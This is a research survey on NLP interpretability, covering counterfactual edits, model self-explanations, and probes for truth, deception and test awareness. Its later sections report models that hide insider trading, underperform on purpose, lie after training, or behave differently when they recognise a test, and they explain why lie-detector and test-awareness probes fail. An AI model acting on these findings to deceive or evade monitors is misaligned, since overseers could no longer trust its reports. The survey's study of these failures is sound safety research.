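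In another experiment, they deliberately put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" in front of the sentence containing the correct answer in 10% of RACE's training examples. A classifier trained on this data scored 84%, the same as the original classifier, so held-out accuracy could not reveal the problem. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits for this classifier contained "interesting to note that". A method that scores the words of the input would have missed the problem, because the phrase was usually not in the input. The result would have been more convincing if they had deleted the phrase from those edits and checked that the prediction changed back, because MiCE's editors normally learn from the classifier's training data and the editor may have picked up the phrase there too.

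### One generator for several purposes

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, separated generating edits from choosing which ones to use. Polyjuice is a version of the language model GPT-2 that they trained on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, some of them from contrast sets. It generates edits without any input from the model under study, and a user can ask for one of eight kinds of change, such as a negation or an insertion, and mark where it should go.

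For evaluation, crowd workers labelled Polyjuice's edits, and Wu and colleagues kept those whose gold label differed from the original's. They tested several published classifiers on each task, and the table gives the scores of the best one:

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.8% | 84.9% | 76.1% |
| Natural language inference | 91.6% | 72.3% | 56.4% |
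| Duplicate questions | 87.5% | 75.3% | 61.1% |

Model performance drops by similar amounts on Polyjuice's edits and on expert-written contrast sets, and Polyjuice's edits take much less time to produce. Each usable edit for natural language inference took about 36 seconds of labelling, compared with about two minutes when people wrote the edits in an earlier project. But the two kinds of edit may not test the same abilities, because Gardner and colleagues' experts worked from a list of what each dataset should cover, and Polyjuice has no such list.

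To improve models, Wu and colleagues added labelled edits to the training data and compared the results with those from adding the same number of ordinary examples. Accuracy on SST-2 barely changed, while accuracy on the IMDb contrast set rose from 92.2% to 94.0%. The duplicate-question model did clearly better on 11 of 27 CheckList tests and worse on two. Most of the gains on other datasets were small.

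For explanation, Wu and colleagues combined edits with SHAP, another method that scores each word's contribution. One model was 98.2% confident that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" were duplicates. SHAP gave "friend" a low score, yet changing it to "woman" in the second question reversed the prediction, while changing "help" to "find" did not. They selected edits like these, where the model's response did not fit the SHAP scores, and asked 13 graduate students to predict the model's answers. Even after seeing the scores and trying about six edits of their own, the students were wrong 45% of the time, which is close to guessing.

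This shows that the word scores left out a lot about the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that seeing the edits would have helped, because the students never had to predict new cases afterwards. Their error rate was also high partly because Wu and colleagues had picked edits that contradicted the scores.

The last use was error analysis. Given a premise about a woman holding a baby by a window, an inference model correctly labelled the hypothesis "This woman is looking out the window." as neutral. It kept that label when Polyjuice inserted "not" but switched to contradiction for "isn't", so it seemed to treat the two forms differently. That was a true explanation of its behaviour on this example but a misleading guide to its behaviour in general. When Wu and colleagues edited 895 neutral items, both forms switched the answer about 43% of the time, while replacing a word like "this" with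 "no" switched it 92.8% of the time.

### Does the right answer change, and does the model's?

How to interpret an edit depends on whether it changes the gold label and whether it changes the model's prediction. Suppose a model correctly labels "The food is great." as positive. The table shows four edits to this sentence, with invented predictions.

| | Prediction changes | Prediction stays the same |
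|---|---|---|
| **Gold label changes** | "The food is awful." → negative. The model passes a contrast-set item. The edit is also a counterfactual explanation. | "The food is far from great." → positive. The model fails a contrast-set item. |
| **Gold label stays the same** | "The grub is great." → negative. This is an adversarial example, and the model fails an invariance test. The edit is also a counterfactual explanation. | "The food here is great." → positive. The model passes an invariance test. |

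A counterfactual explanation is any small edit that changes the prediction, so it can appear in either row. MiCE's edits are of this kind.

Counterfactual explanations therefore need no gold label, so anyone with access to the model can produce them for unannotated text. They explain mistakes as well as correct answers, as Jacovi and Goldberg require. In one RACE story, a passenger jokingly thanks a pilot for "those two trips", meaning his first and his last. The classifier wrongly answered that the passenger had flown twice. When MiCE changed "trips" to "tricks", the answer became "only once", which suggests that the joke caused the error.

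But without a gold label, a counterfactual explanation can't show that a model is wrong. "Awful" and "grub" explain the invented model's behaviour equally well, and only someone who knows what the words mean can tell that one exposes a fault. Similarly, Ross and colleagues' finding about film ratings became a criticism of the classifier only once they judged that it should have used the rest of the review.

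Edits that don't change the prediction can also be informative. If a model still predicts positive after "It is great for kids" becomes "It is great for no one", the user learns that the model missed the reversal in sentiment. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) therefore seems too narrow in counting Polyjuice's output as an explanation only after someone has filtered it for the edits that change the prediction most.

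### Grading explanations with restaurant reviews

Researchers can also use edits to check the explanations that other methods produce. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to rewrite restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal had been different. A worker might change "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." to describe terrible lobster or a friendly waiter. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or not mentioned. The 2,299 original reviews grew to 15,089 texts. Five workers checked the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

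For a model $\mathcal{N}$ that predicts the overall rating, the effect of changing an aspect from $c$ to $c'$ in one review is the difference between two outputs:

$$\text{effect} = \mathcal{N}(x^{c'}) - \mathcal{N}(x^{c})$$

An explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing the edited review $x^{c'}$. Its error is the distance between its estimate and the measured effect, averaged over all pairs. If, say, worse food lowers a model's rating by 1.8 stars and the method predicts a drop of 1.0, the error is 0.8. (Abraham and colleagues compare the probabilities of all five ratings rather than one number.)

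They tested six methods on a BERT model and added a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of worse food, the baseline finds a different review whose aspects match those the edited review would have had, and subtracts the model's output for the original from its output for that review. None of the six methods clearly beat the baseline. INLP, the method behind amnesic probing, tied with it on the direction of the effects but not on their size. The comparison was uneven, since the baseline was told which change to estimate and used predicted labels for all four aspects, while most of the methods were given less information. Still, people who use these methods to learn how much an aspect matters would often have gotten a better estimate from a matching review.

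The edits also measure the model. Changing the opinion of the food from negative to positive raised BERT's rating by 1.90 stars and the human rating by 1.84. For service, the figures were 1.42 and 0.98. Abraham and colleagues take the overall similarity to mean that BERT captured the real effects, but the model seems to have given service too much weight.

Later methods have improved on these results. According to *MCCE* (2024), the best method on CEBaB was a proxy model, which takes the review and a marker for the requested change and predicts how the original model would respond. However, many of CEBaB's edits were large, because workers often had to rewrite most of a review to change one aspect, and they may have changed other things too.

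Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this by having a language model write every text from a list of facts, such as a job applicant's race and experience. To make the edited version, they change one fact, update any facts that depend on it, keep everything else fixed and generate the text again. This gives the exact effect of the change, though only for synthetic texts. Matching methods again did best, this time finding matches with the hidden states of a model trained on the same data, but they still left a lot of room for improvement.

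### Edits to real prompts

Both benchmarks fix the concepts in advance. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead look for odd behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the parameters a and b, it did so in one of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

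Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to evaluate interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour being studied. Three tools that describe a model's hidden states gave it no advantage over reading the conversation alone, nor did they help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely described one as causing the other. We would expect these results if the tools mostly reveal what a model encodes rather than what it uses. The tools were not allowed to intervene on the hidden states, so the results are not evidence against activation patching.

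### Counterfactuals written by the model itself

A language model can write its own counterfactual explanations. Researchers ask it for an answer, ask it to edit the input so that it would answer differently, and then give it the edited input in a new conversation. If its answer doesn't change as intended, the explanation was false.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) did this with seven open models. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to revise a maths problem about the weight of a box so that its answer would be 25. The model then answered 26 to the revised problem, so it failed. The correct answer was 22, but that doesn't affect the result, because the model had to predict its own answer. On maths problems, most models succeeded less than 10% of the time. They did better when they could still see the earlier conversation, so the final answer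 has to come from a new one.

Changing the model's answer is a weak standard if the model can make any edit. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used tasks with so few possible inputs that they could collect the model's answer to every one and find the smallest edit that changed it. In one task, the model decided whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. OpenAI's o3 always changed its own answer, but when it had to change the answer to above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available 46% of the time, which reveals almost nothing about where its answer changes. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest possible edit, o3's edits were tiny and worked only about 40% of the time. Across seven models and three tasks, the models found the smallest working edit in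 14.9% of cases.

The edits probably failed because the models could not predict their own answers, and one model's reasoning suggested that it wasn't trying to predict them. Unstable answers don't explain the failures. In a check on Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt. A poor grasp of distance doesn't explain them either, at least for o3, which always picked the closest of four options in a separate test.

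Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, are more optimistic. Across ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point rise in the share of edits that changed the model's answer, and the edits stayed close to the original text. But they couldn't find the smallest edit in ordinary language that would change the answer, so their results don't contradict Mayne and colleagues'. They also found that asking a model to identify its reasons before editing made its explanations more plausible, because the edits were smaller and closer to the words that people had marked as important, but less faithful, because the edits were less likely to change its answer.

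Explanations in ordinary prose can fail the same test. On one medical question in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), edits to the patient's living conditions and medical history changed a Claude model's answers the most, but its explanations frequently left both out. They always mentioned the physical examination, though editing it hardly affected the answers.

These studies did not test the strongest models of 2026, and training may help. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the models improved even on kinds of prompts they had not trained on. More simply, *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) lets a model send the edited question to a fresh copy of itself, so the model no longer has to guess what it would have answered.

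## Probes for truthfulness and test awareness in current language models

Researchers have also trained probes to predict whether a statement is true, whether a model is lying and whether it takes a prompt to be a test. If such probes worked, testers could use them to check a model's answers and to judge whether it is likely to behave the same way outside a test. Annotators can identify parts of speech by reading the text, but the labels for these probes are much harder to establish because nobody can look up what a model believes.

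### True and false statements

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two early methods. The first, by Azaria and Mitchell, is an ordinary probe trained on about 6,000 statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it for LLaMA 30B, a 2023 model. Probes trained on other topics labelled 81% to 83% of statements about science correctly.

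They then negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "doesn't" would have scored about 18%, because it would misclassify the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. So the negation affected these probes, but far too little. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only between 53% and 60%.

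The second method, by Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It uses pairs made of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and trains a probe $p$ to make this sum small:

$$\bigl(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\bigr)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies that were often above 80%, but Levinstein and Herrmann got only 50% to 57% on simple sentences. At the last layer, their probe gave sentences without a negation an average of 0.97 and sentences with one an average of 0.04. It had learned to detect "not", which brings both terms close to zero whether or not the sentence is true.

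Better training data might fix these faults, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it can isolate truth. Researchers can label only statements they are sure about, and among those, the true ones are nearly the same as the ones commonly believed or accepted by scientists. The method without labels has the same problem, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is not both also add up to one.

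Even a perfectly accurate probe might not reveal beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them or invest according to them. For a probe's output to count as a model's belief, the model would have to use that information as well as encode it. Levinstein and Herrmann consider it an open empirical question whether language models have beliefs at all.

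### Honest and deceptive instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect the intention to deceive rather than falsehood. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team put the same factual statement after two instructions, "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and the same sentence with "a deceptive person". They left out the statement's last five tokens, so it might break off at "The blue whale is the", before it became true or false. A linear probe then learned to tell from the hidden states which instruction preceded the statement.

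They went on to apply the probe to quite different situations, including one in which a model concealed insider trading and one in which it deliberately did badly on a test. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe reached an AUC above 0.96 on such datasets. AUC, also written AUROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and has a simple meaning:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the deceptive response scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one deceptive and one honest response}}$$

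A tied pair counts as half. Suppose three deceptive responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The deceptive response scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks responses, but raising an alarm also requires a threshold. The published 2025 result was that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of single tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average score over tokens. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, and the true false alarm rate above 1%.

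The probe also did much worse on other kinds of deception. When Natarajan and colleagues trained it on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets, its average AUC was 0.689. Its AUC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt instructed the model to lie, but 0.374 on questions where the prompt pressured the model to contradict something it had learned. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe usually gave honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

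Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, and the choice of layer for 2.7%. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the hidden states contained something that separated the responses. But it may have been a peculiarity of each dataset, and probes trained on the sentences about blue whales often didn't pick it up.

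Lies that come from training are even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues made 13 models that hide something, including one trained to assume that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest responses classified correctly. The 2025 probe's median fell from 0.85 on lies induced by prompts to 0.52 on trained ones. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest responses, but the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary conversations, no longer fell between the two groups.

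The best detector, at 0.82, was a language model that read the written reasoning. The comparison favors this detector, because Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies for which the reasoning showed what the model believed. They had good reason to do so, since a model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, or may say it as a reflex, and a lie detector is then right not to flag it. In seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

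Role-play raises the same difficulty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. A probe that detects falsehood also has the wrong target if the model deceives without saying anything false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models do this reliably.

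### Tests that a model recognises

A behavioural test is useful because a model's behaviour in the test is supposed to be a sample of its behaviour in ordinary use. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests when it recognises them as a test and 80% when it doesn't. The model will score 99% on a benchmark that it always recognises as a test, and adding more questions of the same kind will not bring the score closer to 80%. CheckList tests and contrast sets are as open to this problem as any other benchmark, since their sentences rarely look like something a customer would write.

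Researchers disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite experiments in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another study in which such reasoning had at most small effects on open models' answers. Some evaluators already take the effect seriously. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

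Developers usually measure test awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. This count can fall while awareness rises, which is the reason for looking at hidden states instead. Donnelly and colleagues report figures from the UK AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, yet spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

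### A direction from 16 pairs of prompts

Heidari and colleagues used a method that Hua and colleagues introduced in 2025. It starts with 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and differ only in framing. One prompt in a pair might begin "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The edits are as small as those in a contrast set, but the researchers compare the hidden states they produce, so the edited texts and the probe are parts of the same method.

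Let $a_\ell(x)$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$ for the last token of prompt $x$, and let $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ be the ordinary and the test version of pair $i$. The direction is the average difference, scaled to length one:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\bigl(a_\ell(x_i^+) - a_\ell(x_i^-)\bigr), \qquad \hat{v}_\ell = \frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

The score of a new prompt is $a_\ell(x) \cdot \hat{v}_\ell$, and a low score means the prompt looks like a test. Suppose hidden states had two numbers and there were two pairs, with differences of (3, 2) and (3, 6). The average is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with the state (1, 2) scores 2.2 and one with the state (−1, 1) scores 0.2, so the second looks more like a test. Averaging should cancel accidental differences between the versions and keep the consistent effect of changing the framing.

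Heidari and colleagues built this direction in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used it to separate questions from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, from real conversations with a chatbot. The AUC at the best layer was above 0.7 in every model, but it was below 0.5 at several layers of the Olmo models.

The AUC shows that the direction partly separates two collections of text, but those collections also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that these differences are unlikely to be the main reason for the separation, because the 16 pairs used to build the direction hold them constant. The test collections do not, however, and a direction that mainly represents "evaluator" may also respond to formal wording.

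The probe's scores had little connection with what the models wrote. GPT-5.4 rated 3,000 responses from each model on a scale from 0 to 3 for signs of test awareness, and gave at least 93.9% of them a zero. The correlation between these ratings and the probe's scores stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the hidden states towards the test side, the average rating rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points in three models. The direction can therefore influence whether a model talks about being tested, but this doesn't show that the models had taken the unaltered prompts for tests. Pushing the hidden states towards "evaluator" might simply make a model more likely to mention evaluation.

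### Test or test format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined a more common kind of probe, trained to tell benchmark questions from users' requests. Benchmark questions often have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, so Devbunova had a language model rewrite users' requests in that layout. A fourth group of prompts did the reverse, using opening lines from a dialogue benchmark that look like casual conversation. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe of Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests. The second probe was trained on all four groups.

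| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Users' requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe evidently responds to layout. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing the layout had almost no effect. Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept of a test, but this seems too strong. Its test items came from the same four collections as its training items, and the first line of a casual dialogue contains little evidence that a model is being tested. The probe more likely learned to recognise which collection an item came from, which would explain the 100% result.

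The 94.5% also may not be an error. A request rewritten as a multiple-choice question looks like a test, and the model may have taken it for one. The probe is supposed to detect whether the model thinks a prompt is a test, but the prompt's source shows only whether it is one.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues tried to obtain the missing label by training a model to supply it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose X100 models add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. When a system prompt told the model that it was an X100 model, the presence or absence of the sign in each answer indicated whether the model had apparently taken the prompt for a test.

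The label is good but imperfect, because the sign appears mainly in answers to exam-like questions and rarely in answers to requests whose intent is suspicious. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and in 14.8% of answers to real users' requests. Telling the model that it was not being tested cut the rate to below 1% on every dataset where this was tried. But the sign appeared in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, although the original Qwen model had recognised a test there more often.

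Donnelly and colleagues then tested ten linear probes. Four were directions from contrasting prompts, including the one from 16 pairs, and six came from passages of the original model's reasoning that did or did not mention a test. They built all ten on the original model, so that none could have learned the sign's meaning, and applied them to the trained model's hidden states. The table gives the AUC for predicting the sign from the position just before the reasoning begins, which was the best of 11 positions.

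| Prompts | Direction from 16 pairs | Best of the ten probes |
|---|---|---|
| Real users' requests (WildChat) | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 |

Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Any direction that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt will therefore score well on BBH, whatever else it represents. The 16-pair direction would have looked like an excellent detector if it had been tested only there, but it scored 0.427 a few tokens later, at the start of the reasoning. The other three directions from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56.

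The best probe had a median of 0.661, but it scored around 0.8 on two benchmarks and close to chance on the other two, so none of its scores was near the median. The median probably also overstates how well the method works, because it comes from the best of ten probes at the best of 11 positions. Two methods that read hidden states in more elaborate ways did about as well, with medians of 0.717 and 0.632 for their best versions.

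Pushing the hidden states along the 16-pair direction did change how often the sign appeared. On real users' requests, where the direction predicted nothing, a push towards "test" raised the rate from 14.8% to 37.5%, and a push the other way lowered it to 0.9%. A direction can evidently change a model's output even where it has no predictive value, the reverse of BERT's phrase boundaries, which were easy to read but made no difference to its predictions.

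These results don't prove that the information is absent from the hidden states. Training may have changed how the model represents tests, which would make probes built on the original model less effective. Dimofte and colleagues also warn that a poor choice of layer or token can make a signal look absent, although using 11 positions makes that less likely here. But for now, testers can't reliably tell from a model's hidden states whether it took a particular prompt for a test, even with this trained model, which was meant to be an easy case because it relied on conspicuous cues.

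### Probes for Gemini

A probe can be useful without showing what a model believes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. The labels describe the prompts, and security experts can supply them. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every prompt, which can double the cost of running the service. A probe adds very little to that cost because it uses hidden states that Gemini has already computed.

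The difficulty was that inputs in real use differ from those in training. The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores over the prompt. If an attack request of 100 tokens scores 10 per token and sits in 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score zero, the average is about 0.001, and the probe misses the request. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average, which helps on short prompts, but very long prompts still dilute the score in much the same way.

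Kramár and colleagues therefore tried taking the highest score instead of an average. Their MultiMax probe has several scoring rules and adds up the highest token score under each. The probe they selected for further tests is a compromise, which takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

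Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its learned weight. The table gives error rates in percent. The last column combines all the test sets, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
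| Simple average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 | 2.38 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 7.8 | 5.35 |
| Highest window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

On short attacks, the simple average does somewhat worse than most of the other probes but better than MultiMax. Those results give no sign that it will miss 99% of long attacks. MultiMax instead raises false alarms on long prompts, because a prompt with more tokens is more likely to contain one that scores high by accident. Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. The window probe did nearly as well after training only on short prompts.

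The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the Gemini classifier. Kramár and colleagues also used the two together, with the probe classifying the clear cases and Gemini the uncertain ones. This system had a lower combined error than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Google has since put probes informed by this work into public versions of Gemini.

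### Predicting success before the answer

Probes can also save money by estimating, before a model starts to answer, whether it will get a question right. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for this on the hidden states at the end of mathematics and programming questions. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, the probe's AUC on mathematics was 0.78 at low effort. A classifier using only the words of the question scored 0.68, so the hidden states improved the prediction, but much of it was possible from the text alone.

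At high effort, the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0% and the probe's AUC fell to 0.64. An MLP probe still scored 0.76, which Lugoloobi and colleagues take as a sign that the information is present in a less linear form. The evidence for this is mixed, however, because the MLP did far worse than the linear probe at ranking competition problems by how often the model solved them at high effort. The difficulty of the same problems for human students was much easier to decode, with a rank correlation of 0.83 at high effort, compared with 0.40 for the model's own success rate.

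Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to choose which of several models should answer each question, picking a cheap one when it was likely to succeed. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. The saving doesn't depend on whether a model uses the information the probe detects to decide how to answer. A probe that predicted difficulty from the wording of the question would save as much if its predictions were as accurate.

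## Where researchers draw the line between explanation and evaluation

Unlike people who deploy a probe to save money, researchers who survey explanation methods have to decide whether each tool explains anything, because they must include or exclude it. They have made very different choices.

### How the surveys classify the tools

Most of the disagreement is about probes. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* counts them as global explanations because they summarise a whole model. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) do the same in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a survey centred on search systems. But they list as one drawback that probing doesn't establish what role the probed property played in the model's prediction.

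In their survey, Luo and colleagues classify probing as one of three kinds of local interpretation, along with scoring the words of an input and having a model write out its reasons. The term "local" hardly fits probing, because a probe's result is an accuracy over thousands of words. Later, they call probing tasks "more tests for the presence of linguistic knowledge rather than explanations". They hope that causal methods such as amnesic probing will let probes explain a model's judgements.

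Lyu and colleagues separate the question of what a model knows from the question of why it makes a certain prediction. They put probes and behavioural tests under "what". The behavioural tests include challenge sets, for which they cite Gardner and colleagues' paper on contrast sets, and CheckList would presumably belong there too. Their survey is about "why", so it excludes these methods, but it covers amnesic probing as a form of counterfactual intervention. This split closely follows the difference between a model encoding a property and using it.

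Danilevsky and colleagues do not mention probing classifiers, contrast sets or CheckList. They searched the main NLP conferences from 2013 to 2019 for titles containing words like "explainability" and kept 50 of the 107 papers they found. Contrast sets and CheckList appeared too late for this search. Probing classifiers were already in use, but the survey covers only explanations that justify a result to an end user and excludes explanations of a model's general behaviour.

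*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* counts behavioural tests as explanations only if they report separate scores for different kinds of examples. By this standard, an average score on HANS would only measure robustness, but separate scores for each heuristic explain where the model fails. This condition seems too weak, because BERT's 91.5% on the SST-2 sentences containing negation is also a separate score for one kind of example, and it doesn't explain how BERT handles negation.

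The surveys also classify small edits differently. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* lists both counterfactual edits and adversarial examples as local explanations. Lyu and colleagues separate them by purpose, because researchers use counterfactual edits to explain a model's reasoning and adversarial examples to test its robustness. Lyu and colleagues also say that a counterfactual edit should change the meaning and may change the correct label, while an adversarial edit should change neither.

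Saha and colleagues also classify studies by purpose. They include a method that edits a search query until a lower-ranked document overtakes a higher-ranked one, but they leave out studies that edit the documents, because those are about robustness to attacks. The query method counts as an explanation mainly because its developers intended it as one. Someone who wants to know why one document outranks another could learn as much from an edit to the document as from an edit to the query. That method also has no limit on how many words it replaces, so the new query may have little to do with the old one.

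### Five criteria applied to the seven cases

These choices rest on five criteria. A method is more likely to count as an explanation if it concerns one answer rather than a general ability, uses the model's internals, compares the model with itself rather than with a gold label, tests a cause rather than a correlation, and serves end users rather than developers. In the table, "yes" means the criterion favours calling the case an explanation.

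| Case | One answer | Internals | No gold label | Cause | End users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading parts of speech from a model's hidden states | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Removing a property to see whether the model uses it (amnesic probing) | no | yes | partly | yes | no |
| Inference models tested for reliance on word overlap between premise and hypothesis (HANS) | no | no | no | no | no |
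| Contrast sets for ten language datasets | partly | no | no | yes | no |
| CheckList applied to commercial sentiment analysers | no | no | partly | partly | no |
| Small edits to a text used both as explanations and as tests (MiCE) | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly |
| Probes for truthfulness and test awareness in current language models | yes | yes | no | partly | no |

No criterion sorts all seven cases well. HANS gets "no" in every column, yet BERT's errors on it support a rough global explanation.

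The number of answers a method covers is a poor guide to whether it explains them. A test-awareness probe scores each prompt separately, so it looks like a local explanation, but the common version responds mostly to the layout of exam questions. Amnesic probing concerns BERT's behaviour in general, so a criterion that accepts only local explanations would exclude it, even though it showed that BERT uses part of speech to decide when to predict a small grammatical word.

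Whether a method uses a model's internals does not reliably separate explanation from evaluation. Google's probes for cyberattacks read Gemini's hidden states, but only to classify prompts, not to explain the model. CheckList uses only a model's inputs and outputs, yet its test with doctors and secretaries helped explain the errors by showing that they depended on the combination of gender and profession.

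The criterion about gold labels misclassifies CheckList's invariance tests. They compare the model's predictions only with each other, so they would count as explanation, but the number of labels that change when "Cuba" becomes "Canada" is as much a test score as the number of wrong labels. Part-of-speech probes examine the model's internal states, but the criterion would wrongly count them as evaluation because they are scored against tags chosen by annotators.

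Cause is the most useful of the five. Lyu and colleagues describe AlterRep, whose developers studied sentences such as "The man that they see [blank] here", where the verb should be "is" to agree with "man". The developers altered the hidden states of BERT-style models so that the blank appeared to lie inside the clause "that they see", and "are" became much more likely relative to "is". An ordinary probe could have found the clause boundary without showing that it affects the model's choice of verb.

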